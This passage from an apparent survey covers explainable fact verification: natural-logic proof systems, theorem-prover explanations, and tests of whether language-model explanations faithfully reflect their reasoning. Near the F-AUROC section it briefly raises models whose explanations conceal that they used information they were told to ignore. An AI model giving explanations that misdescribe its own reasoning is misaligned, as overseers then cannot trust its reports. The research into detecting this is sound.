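| Proof | Verdict | $s_p$ | $s_v$ | Sum |
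|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | not enough information | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| B | refuted | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 |

Proof A has the more probable operators, but QA-NatVer selects B because the language model, when asked directly for a verdict, rated "refuted" more likely. The displayed proof leads to "refuted" but doesn't show that the model was asked directly. QA-NatVer therefore seems to choose its proofs partly to fit a verdict that the model has reached by other means, though Aly and colleagues don't describe their method this way.

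The score $s_v$ can't change an operator, only choose between different ways of dividing up the claim, and it doesn't affect the verdict if all the candidate proofs lead to the same one. When Aly and colleagues removed it, accuracy on FEVER fell from 64.0% to 60.3%. So it changed the verdict for at least 3.7% of claims, and probably more, since some changes will have been for the worse. A developer could show where this happens by flagging every claim for which the proof with the best $s_p$ leads to a different verdict from the one the system gives.

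Judging by the accuracy figures, the operators also seem to improve accuracy beyond what the language model achieves alone. T-Few, a method for training classifiers on few examples, uses the same language model to predict verdicts directly.

| System | Training claims | Accuracy on FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| ProoFVer | 32 | 36.2 |
| T-Few, verdict only | 32 | 59.4 |
| QA-NatVer without $s_v$ | 32 | 60.3 |
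| QA-NatVer | 32 | 64.0 |
| QA-NatVer with Flan-T5, a larger model | 32 | 70.3 |
| ProoFVer | over 140,000 | 78.5 |

With 32 examples, ProoFVer is barely better than guessing, because BART has to learn a new output format. QA-NatVer's language model can already answer questions, including in other languages. On a Danish dataset, QA-NatVer reached 61.0% with no additional training data, while the fully trained ProoFVer, which needed a machine translation of each claim, reached 56.9%.

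Asking separate questions seems to help more than using a stronger model. Aly and colleagues also prompted ChatGPT, a far larger model than QA-NatVer's, to pick one of the six operators for each pair. Its accuracy was 52.1%, nearly 12 points lower than QA-NatVer's. Part of that gap arises because the ChatGPT version could not merge spans. QA-NatVer with the same restriction got 56.3%, so the differences in questions and model account for about four points.

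### Adding arithmetic for tables

Natural logic compares expressions, so it can't check a claim that requires counting or adding numbers from a table. TabVer, which Aly and Vlachos built to check such claims, does the calculation first and then compares the result with the claim.

One of their examples is the claim that in 2018 the Spanish district of Ortegal had three municipalities and a population larger than 12,000. The table lists four municipalities with their populations. TabVer splits the claim in two and has a language model write a question about each important span, such as what the total population of Ortegal was in 2018. A second model extracts the relevant numbers and writes out the calculation, 3,945 + 1,126 + 1,363 + 5,804 = 12,238. Constrained decoding stops it from extracting numbers that aren't in the table or using functions outside a short list. The answer then takes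 the place of the evidence span in the proof:

| Claim span | Answer from the table | Operator | Verdict for this part |
|---|---|---|---|
| had three municipalities | COUNT 4 | alternation | refuted |
| had a population larger than 12,000 | SUM 12,238 | forward entailment | supported |

A fixed rule combines the verdicts on the parts. The claim is supported if every part is supported and refuted if any part is refuted. Otherwise, the verdict is "not enough information". In a single proof, the same two operators in this order would also have ended in "not enough information".

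TabVer's proofs explain more than ProoFVer's, because a reader can redo the addition and check the numbers against the table. But a neural network still chooses the function, and that choice determines whether 12,238 is the right number to compare with the claim. Aly and Vlachos worked out by hand which functions 160 claims required, and TabVer chose correctly for 76.0% of them. It was right every time for sums but only 46.4% of the time for counting.

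They also tested the operators by changing numbers in claims that TabVer had correctly marked as supported. Under the guidelines for the FEVEROUS dataset, a claim is false if its number doesn't match exactly, unless a word like "about" qualifies it. When they added 1 to the number, TabVer still returned "supported" for 36.3% of the claims, compared with 63.4% for a classifier and 57.7% for a system that writes database queries. When they changed the number by 25%, TabVer still returned "supported" for 23.6%. TabVer compares numbers better than the other two systems, but its proofs can't be relied on to catch a wrong figure.

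Producing proofs did not reduce TabVer's accuracy either. With 64 training examples and the correct tables supplied, it got 71.4% of verdicts right on the FEVEROUS claims whose evidence is in tables. A classifier based on the same language model that writes TabVer's questions and calculations got 68.0%, and always answering "refuted" would have got 61.7%.

### Proofs from a prompted model

Zero-NatVer, the prompted system of Strong and colleagues, also uses yes-or-no questions about each pair of spans. When Strong and colleagues picked one wording per operator at random, F1 scores varied with a standard deviation of 3.53 points, and a finished proof doesn't show this variation. They therefore average the answers to ten wordings for each operator.

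Isolated spans again contain too little context, and Zero-NatVer's solution brings back the problem that QA-NatVer's questions were meant to solve. As in the *Oliver Twist* example, Llama3-8B writes a note about each pair while it has access to both full texts, and any signal in the note restricts the operators:

| Signal in the note | Operators the system considers |
|---|---|
| Support | equivalence, forward entailment |
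| Refutation | negation, reverse entailment, alternation |
| None | all five |

If none of these fits, the system assigns independence, as QA-NatVer does. So after a note that signals support, no answer to the questions can make that step refute the claim. In such cases, the note largely determines how the step can affect the verdict, even though the note is not part of the proof.

Removing the notes lowered accuracy by 6.78 points on average across four datasets, and from 70.01% to 55.22% on public health claims. This effect is larger than that of QA-NatVer's $s_v$, although the two were measured on different datasets. Showing the notes next to the operators would make the proofs more complete. But as with other free-text explanations, it would be hard for a reader to tell whether the notes describe how the model reached its judgement.

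### Language models with theorem provers

Other researchers use a language model to translate sentences into formal logic. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) do this in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* to check and repair explanations in natural language inference. In their system, an explanation is a set of facts that, together with the premise, should entail the hypothesis.

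The language model first identifies who did what to whom in each sentence and then writes a formula. "The father and son kicked the ball" becomes

$$\exists x, y, z, e.\ \text{Father}(x) \land \text{Son}(y) \land \text{Ball}(z) \land \text{Kicked}(e) \land \text{Agent}(e, x) \land \text{Agent}(e, y) \land \text{Patient}(e, z).$$

In words, there was a kicking event $e$, the father and the son did the kicking, and the ball was kicked. Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks formal proofs, then calls several automatic provers to try to derive the hypothesis. If they fail, the language model drafts a proof in small steps. The first step that fails shows what is missing, and the model rewrites the explanation and tries again, up to ten times.

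In one example, the premise is that a man and a woman are sitting on a park bench, and the hypothesis is that there are people outside. The explanation adds that the man and woman are at the park. The provers still can't derive the hypothesis, because they haven't been given the fact that people at a park are outside. A theorem prover needs every such fact stated, even though human readers fill them in without noticing.

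Quan and colleagues compared their system with Explanation-Refiner, an earlier system of the same kind, on 100 examples from each of three datasets, with DeepSeek-V3 as the language model. The figures are the percentages of explanations that the provers accepted.

| Dataset | Explanation-Refiner, at first | Explanation-Refiner, after rewriting | New system, at first | New system, after rewriting |
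|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 25 | 69 | 41 | 95 |
| QASC | 4 | 38 | 17 | 90 |
| WorldTree | 3 | 31 | 7 | 73 |

Before any explanations were rewritten (the columns headed "at first"), the new system accepted 41% of the e-SNLI explanations and the old one only 25%, even though both used the same language model and datasets. The difference comes from how the two systems translate the sentences and search for proofs. A rejection may therefore mean that the explanation has a gap, or only that the translation was poor.

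A prover can also accept a proof that rests on false premises. Quan and colleagues note that a formula stating that all animals are mammals could help prove a theorem even though it is false, so they prompt the language model to look for quantifiers that are too broad. Because anything follows from contradictory premises, the system also uses the provers to try to derive "False" from the formulas. If this succeeds, the language model revises the formulas.

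The finished proof guarantees that the formulas for the premise and explanation entail the formula for the hypothesis. This is a stronger guarantee about the argument than ProoFVer offers, because Isabelle checks every inference and nothing checks ProoFVer's operators. But the system kept rewriting the argument until it reached a given conclusion. If another model had already classified the sentence pair, the proof would not explain how that model did so. A fact verification system could instead base its verdict on whether the provers succeed. Its proofs would then be faithful by construction in the same sense as ProoFVer's, but the translation into logic would remain unexplained.

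### Valid proofs of the wrong claim

Kekatos and colleagues regard translation as the most serious risk of such systems. A prover's guarantee applies only to the formula it is given, which may differ in meaning from the original sentence. If the translation is wrong and nobody notices, the system issues what they call a "confidently wrong certificate". They consider this worse than no certificate, because people question a formal proof less than a bare prediction. One recent study measured the problem in legal reasoning, but Kekatos and colleagues found no equivalent for fact-checking, so nobody knows how common it is there.

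Aly and Vlachos give an example from Binder, the system in their comparison that translates claims into database queries. The claim was that the company Asiacom was a major stakeholder in Globe Telecom. Binder's query ran correctly, but it checked only that Asiacom was a major stakeholder, not that the stake was in Globe Telecom, so it would have returned the same answer for a table about a different company.

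A natural-logic proof has to account for every word of the claim, so it can't drop "Globe Telecom" without a step that shows the omission. It can still contain a comparable error, because a wrong operator is in effect a mistranslation of the relation between two spans. ProoFVer's construction ensures only that the verdict follows from the operators. Kekatos and colleagues write that it also ensures that the evidence entails the published justification, but the operator audit contradicts this, since the evidence doesn't entail a proof in which a third of the operators are wrong.

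Natural logic does make mistakes easier to find and correct. In the DJ Fresh proof, a reader needs no training in logic to see that "is a single by" doesn't support "is mistakenly attributed", and correcting that one operator gives the right verdict. A mistake in a formula with seven predicates is much harder to spot. The audit was possible only because ProoFVer writes out its intermediate steps, whereas a classifier that had learned the same shortcuts would have produced no steps to inspect.

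The risk of mistranslation may be worth taking when claims depend on arithmetic. Kekatos and colleagues describe VeriFin, a 2026 system that checks financial claims by passing them to a solver along with data from company filings. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison systems accepted between 6 and 92. Natural logic could not have done these calculations, and numbers in company filings are harder to mistranslate than ordinary prose.

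### Sound proofs that still mislead

A proof with no errors can still support a claim that misleads readers. In *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) raise this objection to logic-based fact-checking in general, and their examples include ProoFVer and Zero-NatVer.

Suppose a system's only evidence is that tariffs for France will go up by 10%, and it has to check the claim that tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up by 10%. In formal logic "A" entails "A or B", so the claim is supported. But people who hear "A or B" normally conclude that B is possible, so here they would believe that other countries may face higher tariffs, for which there is no evidence. Similarly, the evidence entails that French tariffs might go up, but readers of that claim would think the matter was still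 undecided.

In natural logic, both claims would get the verdict "supported". "France" is more specific than "France or some other European countries", so the correct operator is forward entailment. The same operator applies to "will go up" and "may go up".

Chan and colleagues support their argument with research on how people reason and interpret language, and constructed the tariff examples themselves. They don't measure how often such claims occur or how often existing systems approve them. Some of their examples, such as a claim that repeats a sentence, are unlikely to come up in practice. But claims with "or", "if" and "possible" are common, and Chan and colleagues expect that people who want to spread misinformation could use language models to produce many that are technically true.

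Showing readers the proof could help. In the tariff example, they would see "France or some other European countries" next to "France" and realise that the evidence covers only France. But Chan and colleagues argue that many users won't read proofs, and that those who do may not notice what a sentence implies beyond its literal meaning. Warren and colleagues give this some support, having found that people consulted the evidence less often when they were given a written explanation.

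Chan and colleagues would instead have a language model list the conclusions readers are likely to draw from a claim, check each one with logic, and lower the claim's score for each that fails. For the tariff claim, the list should include the possibility of higher tariffs elsewhere, which the evidence doesn't support. They have not yet built or tested such a system. It would also rely on a neural network to choose which conclusions to check, so the proofs wouldn't explain why the network chose those and missed others.

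## Testing free-text explanations by changing the input

People can check a ProoFVer proof one operator at a time, but an explanation in ordinary sentences has no operators to check. Nobody can find the reasons for a label by inspecting a large network directly either, so researchers change the input, run the model again, and compare the effect on the label with the effect on the explanation. Most of their experiments use e-SNLI and commonsense datasets, but the same procedures would work for a claim and its evidence.

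### Two necessary conditions

If the same process produces the label and the explanation, damaging the input should affect both. Wiegreffe and colleagues based two tests of their label-first T5 model on this idea.

The first test, robustness equivalence, adds random noise to the vectors that represent the input tokens. The researchers gradually increase the noise and record how many labels change and how good the explanations are. They measure explanation quality by how much the explanations improve another model's accuracy when added to its input. The model fails the test if noise makes its explanations much worse but leaves its labels mostly unchanged, or the reverse.

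T5 passed this test. On CoS-E v1.0, its answers and explanations were both stable up to a noise variance of 15, and both had broken down by 20. At 15, the model still answered the hamburger question with "have fun" and gave a sensible explanation. At 20, it gave no valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger".

This is weak evidence, because enough noise will garble anything the decoder writes. When the noise was strong, T5 often failed to write the marker between the label and the explanation, and Wiegreffe and colleagues then counted the label as wrong. The label and the explanation could therefore both get worse at the same noise levels even if different parts of the network produced them.

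The second test, feature-importance agreement, checks whether the label and the explanation depend on the same input words. It uses gradients, which measure how much a tiny change to a token's vector would change the model's scores for its output. For input token $i$ with vector $x_i$, the two importance scores are

$$a_i^{\text{label}} = \sum_{k \in \text{label}} \lVert \nabla_{x_i} \ell_k \rVert_1, \qquad a_i^{\text{expl}} = \sum_{k \in \text{explanation}} \lVert \nabla_{x_i} \ell_k \rVert_1,$$

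where $\ell_k$ is the model's score for output token $k$. The researchers mask the 10%, 20% or 30% of tokens that matter most for the label, retrain the model on the masked data and record the quality of its explanations. They also do the reverse, masking the tokens that matter most for the explanation and recording label accuracy. The model fails if this does no more harm than masking random tokens.

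T5 passed this test too, in both directions and on all three datasets. But masking random tokens is an easy baseline to beat. Nouns and verbs matter for almost anything a model does with a sentence, so two unrelated processes could both depend on them. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) also object that the thresholds for passing were loose, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the two conditions as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Both tests measure a model's average behaviour, so they can't show that a particular explanation is unfaithful.

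### Inserting words that change the label

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, designed two tests that examine individual explanations. The counterfactual test has three steps:

1. Run the model on an input and record the label.
2. Insert a word or short phrase, run the model again, and record the new label and explanation.
3. If the label has changed, look for the inserted words in the new explanation. If none of them appear, the explanation is unfaithful.

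If inserting words into the input changes the model's label, a faithful explanation should mention those words, because the label depends on them. In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model labels the pair neutral and explains, "Not all men are tall." After the researchers insert "blue" before "suit", the label changes to contradiction. The new label is reasonable because the man's suit is black, but the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person," doesn't mention "blue".

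Atanasova and colleagues used two methods to choose which words to insert. The first put random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. The second used another model, the editor, which they trained to fill in masked words so that they fit a given label. They then gave the editor a label other than the one the tested model had predicted, and it generated words that might change the prediction to that label. Each method tried four positions per input and four candidates at each position.

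They tested T5-base in the four designs that Hase and colleagues had compared, using the e-SNLI, CoS-E and ComVE datasets. In ComVE, the model has to pick which of two sentences goes against common sense. The figures are the percentages of test inputs for which either method found an unfaithful explanation.

| Design | e-SNLI | CoS-E | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, label and explanation predicted separately | 34.63 | 51.06 | 48.20 |
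| One network, label first | 31.05 | 48.62 | 42.90 |
| Two networks, explanation first | 35.63 | 59.04 | 48.70 |
| Two networks, one explanation for each possible label | 37.04 | 52.02 | 51.90 |

An input counts as a failure if any one of the insertions produces an unfaithful explanation, so these figures grow with the number of attempts and are not overall rates of unfaithfulness. For the design in the last row, random words exposed failures on 20.36% of e-SNLI inputs, the editor on 27.39%, and the two together on 37.04%. The test also evaluates explanations of altered inputs, some of which make little sense, not the model's original explanations.

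Other features of the test make the figures too low. An input counts as a pass if no insertion changes the label, although it then provides no evidence about whether the explanation is faithful. With the same design, the label changed for 67.31% of e-SNLI inputs, and the test detected unfaithful explanations for 55.03% of those.

The test could also wrongly fail an explanation that paraphrases the inserted word, but Atanasova and colleagues checked 800 instances by hand and found no paraphrases. A harder problem is that an explanation can omit the inserted word and still give another genuine reason for the label.

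The Magic Johnson example shows how this could happen in fact verification. Suppose a model labels the claim "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers" as "supported". The test then inserts "never" before "played", and the model changes its verdict to "refuted", with the explanation that Johnson spent 13 seasons with the Lakers. This explanation fails the test because it doesn't contain "never", even if it is a good account of what happened because the model did compare the claim with the evidence.

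The explanation would have passed if it had ended "so it is false that he never played for them", even if the model had ignored the evidence and reacted only to "never". The test can show that a word influenced the verdict, but not how the model used that word.

### Rebuilding the input from the explanation

Atanasova and colleagues' other test, input reconstruction, checks whether the reasons in an explanation are enough to produce the label. The researchers build a new input from those reasons alone and run the model on it. The explanation is unfaithful if the label changes.

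For e-SNLI, they built the new inputs from the set phrases in its explanations. In one example, the hypothesis was that some people were having a chat before going into their work building. The model labeled it neutral and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The new premise was therefore "People are talking" and the new hypothesis was "They are having a chat". The model changed its label to entailment for this pair, which contradicts its explanation, so the explanation failed the test.

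For ComVE, they replaced the sensible sentence in each pair with the explanation. The model should still reject the other sentence. They found no workable rule for CoS-E. The figures are again percentages of all test inputs.

| Design | e-SNLI, input rebuilt | e-SNLI, unfaithful | ComVE, unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, label and explanation predicted separately | 39.49 | 7.7 | 36.9 |
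| One network, label first | 44.87 | 7.8 | 40.3 |
| Two networks, explanation first | 39.99 | 9.7 | 22.7 |
| Two networks, one explanation for each possible label | 43.32 | 9.3 | 28.5 |

The e-SNLI failure rates look low partly because the researchers could rebuild fewer than half of the inputs. Of the explanations for inputs they did rebuild, 17% to 24% failed. On ComVE, the label-first design had the fewest failures in the counterfactual test but the most in the reconstruction test, so neither test alone shows which design is more faithful.

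A failure is also harder to interpret here. As with the hamburger question, an explanation often makes little sense without the original input, so a label may change because the new input lacks context, even if the stated reason did play a part. Some rebuilt inputs are strange. One ComVE pair became "Lawyers do not treat people" and "He went to a lawyer to cure his sickness", and the model rejected the first sentence. The original pairs contain two versions of the same statement, so the model had little training on pairs like this.

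A version of this test for fact verification could keep the claim and replace the evidence with the explanation. But a model that refutes every claim containing "did not" would pass, because those words would still be in the claim.

### Counting unnecessary mentions

A model can pass the counterfactual test by repeating its whole input as the explanation. The explanation will always include the inserted word, but readers won't learn which words mattered. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out this flaw and proposes also recording how often explanations mention words that made no difference.

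Suppose a researcher makes 200 edits, each inserting one word, and sorts them by whether the word changed the label and whether the new explanation mentions it:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Not influential | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The counterfactual test uses only the top row. The explanations left out 20 of the 50 influential words, so the miss rate is 40%. The phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, uses all four cells:

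$$\phi = \frac{30 \times 120 - 20 \times 30}{\sqrt{50 \times 150 \times 60 \times 140}} \approx 0.38.$$

A value of 1 would mean that the explanations mention exactly the influential words, and 0 that mentions are unrelated to influence.

Now suppose a model mentions nine out of ten inserted words, regardless of their influence. It mentions 45 of the 50 influential words and 135 of the other 150. Its miss rate is 10%, but phi is 0 because its numerator is $45 \times 15 - 5 \times 135 = 0$. If the model mentions every word, its miss rate falls to 0% and phi becomes 0/0, which researchers count as 0. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues train models on a score of this kind in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), and note that a model that never mentions the inserted word also gets 0.

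Siegel and colleagues' 2024 version, the correlational counterfactual test, also replaces the yes-or-no measure of influence with a graded one. A word that moves a label's probability from 49% to 51% can change the model's answer, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% may not, although its effect is far larger. They measure influence as the total variation distance between the label probabilities before the edit, $P$, and after it, $Q$:

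$$\text{TVD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|.$$

In one example, the premise is that four horses are pulling a carriage, and the hypothesis is that the horses are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" in the premise lowers the probability of neutral from 75.0% to 4.9% and raises that of contradiction from 23.6% to 94.4%. The distance between the two predictions is 0.70. The new explanation includes the inserted word: "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." The score for a dataset is the correlation between these distances and whether the explanations include the inserted words.

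Siegel and colleagues used the test on three sizes of Llama 2, showing each model 20 worked examples with human explanations. In place of CoS-E they used ECQA, which has longer explanations for questions from the same source. These are the results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters:

| Dataset | Miss rate, label first | Correlation, label first | Miss rate, explanation first | Correlation, explanation first |
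|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 | 37.2% | 0.304 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 | 28.8% | 0.038 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 | 69.2% | 0.238 |

ECQA has the lowest miss rates and the lowest correlations. Its explanations are long and repeat much of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not they mattered. Writing the explanation first raised the correlation only on ComVE.

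### When influential words are rare

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, returned to the simpler phi coefficient, which requires the model's answers but not its probabilities. Across their experiments, the phi coefficient accounted for 92% of the variance in the graded score, while the original counterfactual test accounted for 9%.

They also found a weakness that both correlations share. In the example with 200 edits, the explanations mention 60% of the influential words (the hit rate $h$) and 20% of the others (the false-alarm rate $f$). If $k$ is the ratio of influential to uninfluential edits, then

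$$\phi = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(h - f)}{\sqrt{(hk + f)\big((1-h)k + (1-f)\big)}}.$$

With 50 influential edits and 150 others, $k$ is 1/3 and phi is 0.38, as before. But random insertions seldom change a good model's answer. For Qwen 2.5 72B on ComVE, only 1.4% did. At that rate, phi falls to about 0.12 even if the hit and false-alarm rates stay the same, so phi scores from different datasets are hard to compare. When influential words are rare, phi also penalises false alarms more than misses, which favours short explanations.

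Their solution, F-AUROC, uses only the two rates. The researchers ask the model for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for each. The score is the area under the outer boundary of these points. It ranges from 0.5 for explanations that carry no information about influence to 1 for perfect ones. With the single point from the example, the area is $(1 + 0.6 - 0.2)/2 = 0.7$, regardless of how rare influential edits are.

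Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families, using 20,000 edits per dataset. Within each family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores, and models that were better at the tasks gave more faithful explanations by every measure.

The trend is encouraging, but it may not extend to cases where an accurate explanation would reveal that a model did something it was not supposed to do. These experiments use common-sense tasks, where the reasons that people find plausible are often the ones that lead an accurate model to its answer. A model that has learned to write plausible explanations will then mention the words that influenced its answer without describing its own reasoning. Siegel and colleagues raise this possibility, and suggest testing models on tasks where the best strategy is to use information they have been told to ignore.

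Even a large model's answer can depend on a word that seems irrelevant. In one example, the premise describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and the hypothesis is that an older man is outdoors. Qwen 2.5 72B gave the neutral label a probability of 99.8%. After the researchers inserted "greyish" before "building", the model gave entailment a probability of 93.8% and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. The explanation is plausible, and only a comparison with the original input shows that it omits the effect of "greyish".

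These tests can still miss a word's importance. If the input already contains a sufficient reason for the label, inserting a second one changes little, even if the model uses both. The tests insert only adjectives and adverbs, one at a time, and detect mentions by matching words, so they miss synonyms and would count "the colour of the building is irrelevant" as a mention of "colour".

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) addresses some of these problems by working with concepts instead of words. For each concept in a question, the method estimates how much changing the concept affects the model's answers and how often the model's explanations imply that it had an effect. Explanations are faithful to the extent that these two estimates agree. For the Magic Johnson claim, the concepts might be the team and whether the sentence is negated. The result depends on how well the researchers identify the concepts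 and interpret the explanations.

Sun adapted the counterfactual test to fact-checking systems that explain why they are uncertain. In this version, an edit is influential if it changes the entropy of the verdict probabilities (how evenly they are spread), even if the verdict stays the same.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that such tests measure self-consistency, not faithfulness. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The tests compare a model's outputs, which can agree even if unrelated parts of the network produce them. A model could also use the same parameters to produce its outputs and still contradict itself.

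They ran several published tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task, and the results often disagreed. The table below shows results for four of the models on ComVE, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. The last two columns show the percentage of explanations that were faithful according to each test.

| Model | Accuracy | Counterfactual test | Input reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
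| Mistral 7B, chat version | 94 | 75 | 48 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat version | 62 | 86 | 19 |
| Falcon 7B | 48 | 22 | 95 |
| GPT-2 | 49 | 35 | 100 |

Falcon and GPT-2 couldn't do the task, yet they had the best results for input reconstruction. A model that always picks the first sentence, for example, never changes its answer, so all its explanations pass. A test result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model's accuracy and how often its answers change.

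Parcalabescu and Frank's alternative, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input token contributes to the label with how much it contributes to the explanation. To measure a token's contribution, called its Shapley value, the researchers mask many combinations of the other input tokens and average how much adding the token changes the probability of an output token. A long input has too many combinations to try them all, so they use a random sample.

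For each output token, they divide the Shapley values by the sum of their absolute values, so that the contributions are on the same scale. Averaging these over the label's tokens gives a contribution $c_j^{\text{label}}$ for each input token $j$, and averaging over the explanation's tokens gives $c_j^{\text{expl}}$. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j c_j^{\text{label}}\, c_j^{\text{expl}}}{\sqrt{\sum_j \big(c_j^{\text{label}}\big)^2}\; \sqrt{\sum_j \big(c_j^{\text{expl}}\big)^2}}.$$

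It ranges from −1 to 1, and a low value is a sign that the label and the explanation depend on different parts of the input.

Suppose that two models refute the claim that Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers and cite his 13 seasons there, but only one of them used the evidence. With invented contributions for three parts of the input, the calculation is:

| Part of the input | Contribution to the explanation | Contribution to the verdict, shortcut model | Contribution to the verdict, evidence-based model |
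|---|---|---|---|
| "did not" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| "Lakers" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| "13 seasons" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| CC-SHAP | | 0.31 | 0.93 |

CC-SHAP can therefore distinguish two models that give the same verdict and the same explanation. The scores measured in practice were much closer together. On e-SNLI, the models' average scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.18 for explanations written after the label. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral scored higher than the base versions, and scores showed no clear trend with model size. The calculation is slow, taking about four minutes per example.

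A low CC-SHAP score may be harmless, because an explanation has to name people and things that had little effect on the label. CC-SHAP also ignores what the explanation says, so a false explanation can still score high. For example, a model could base both its verdict and its explanation on the words "did not" but write that the evidence was decisive. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that CC-SHAP is another measure of self-consistency, though they consider it closer to the model's inner workings than tests that only compare outputs.

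In reply, Siegel and colleagues argue that changing the input does reveal something about the model's reasoning. If inserting a word changes the label probabilities, then the model's reasoning depends on that word in that context, and an explanation may or may not reflect that dependence. They add that looking inside the model does not guarantee a reliable test. One method searched a model's internal activations for features that represent whether a statement is true, but later researchers found that it often picked up unrelated features.

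This is a good defence of using the tests to find unfaithful explanations, because the explanation that never mentions "greyish" is incomplete whichever parameters produced it. It is a weaker defence of trusting an explanation that passes, since an explanation can mention every influential word and still misdescribe how the model used them. Atanasova and colleagues warn that a model with a perfect score on their tests may still give unfaithful explanations.

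Researchers can make progress by checking the tests themselves. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses edited models to obtain pairs of explanations in which one is known to be more faithful than the other. A test's diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it gives the more faithful explanation the higher score. Random scoring would be right about half the time. This lets researchers evaluate a test without relying on its agreement with other tests, although a test that works on edited models may not work as well on others.

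### Models that change their answers anyway

All these tests attribute a change in the label to the edit. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, object that large language models often give different answers to the same input. The models' explanations also vary between runs. A label that changes after a word is inserted might therefore have changed anyway, and an explanation that omits the word might have mentioned it on another run. This matters in practice. When Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the tests three times on the same ComVE examples, the results of the existing tests varied widely, while CC-SHAP was much more stable.

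Most of the variation between runs comes from sampling, where the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Siegel and colleagues avoid this in both of their papers by always taking the most probable token, and Cheah and colleagues do the same. An edit is then the only intended difference between two runs, but a deployed system that samples its answers may behave differently. For such a system, testers could run each version of the input many times and count an edit as influential only if it changes the label more often than rerunning the same input does.

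Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that language models are sensitive to trivial changes, such as a missing comma. An inserted word may therefore change the label regardless of what the word means. A tester could check for this by inserting several unrelated words at the same position. If most of them change the label, the particular word is not the reason. The explanation is still incomplete, because it makes the verdict seem well founded when almost any small edit would overturn it.

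Their last objection is especially relevant to fact verification. A language model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. Suppose it explains a verdict by citing the sentence about Johnson's 13 seasons with the Lakers, and the verdict stays the same after a tester deletes that sentence. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that this can count as evidence against the explanation, since the model didn't need the sentence it cited. But the model may have used both the sentence and its memory, either of which would have been enough. Swapping in contrary evidence, as in Symmetric FEVER, is a better test. The evidence and the model's memory then lead to different verdicts, so if the verdict still doesn't change, the evidence didn't determine it.

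## Testing whether explanations help an observer predict the model

Someone who knows how a model reaches its verdicts should be better at predicting what it will do. Researchers therefore also test an explanation by asking an observer (a person or another model) to predict the model's output with and without it, and they compare the accuracy of the predictions. A model is simulatable to the extent that the observer's predictions are correct.

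*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) distinguishes two forms of the test. In forward simulation, the observer predicts the output that the explanation is about. In counterfactual simulation, the observer predicts the model's output for a related input.

The unfaithful Magic Johnson explanation does well in a forward test, because an observer who reads about his 13 seasons with the Lakers will correctly predict "refuted". Changing the evidence to say that he played only for the Giants reveals that the explanation is unfaithful, because the observer will then expect "supported", but a model that relies on "did not" will still return "refuted".

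### Predicting a verdict from its proof

Krishna and colleagues ran a forward test of ProoFVer's proofs with 15 people, mostly computing researchers. Each person predicted the model's verdict on 24 claims, half shown with the proof and the evidence sentences it quotes, and half with all five retrieved sentences but no proof. Both conditions used the same 60 claims, and three people judged each claim in each condition, for a total of 360 predictions. The proofs used English phrases instead of operators, such as "Claim span follows from evidence span" for forward entailment. The figures are percentages of correct predictions.

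| ProoFVer's verdict | With the proof | With the evidence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 91.67 | 73.33 |
| Refuted | 86.67 | 70.00 |
| Not enough information | 66.67 | 65.00 |
| All | 81.67 | 69.44 |

The proofs barely helped when the verdict was "not enough information". People often filled the gap in the evidence with their own knowledge and predicted one of the other verdicts.

Part of the improvement may have come from people who saw a proof having fewer irrelevant sentences to read, since the other condition included everything the retriever had found. A fairer comparison would have used the same sentences in both conditions. KGAT and CorefBERT also gave the same verdict as ProoFVer on all 60 claims, so the study can't show whether proofs help people anticipate verdicts that only ProoFVer would give.

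Aly and colleagues later compared ProoFVer's proofs with QA-NatVer's, using six people and the 20 claims from their operator audit. This time people saw only the proof, again with phrases instead of operators. Three people judged each proof, and nobody judged both proofs for the same claim. Participants correctly predicted QA-NatVer's verdict 90% of the time and ProoFVer's 76.9%, a difference of about eight predictions out of 60 per system. Nobody made predictions from the evidence alone, so the study doesn't show whether either kind of proof helps people predict verdicts better than the evidence does.

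The same people rated the proofs for plausibility on a five-point scale. QA-NatVer's proofs averaged 4.61 and ProoFVer's 4.16, although more than a third of ProoFVer's operators in this sample were wrong.

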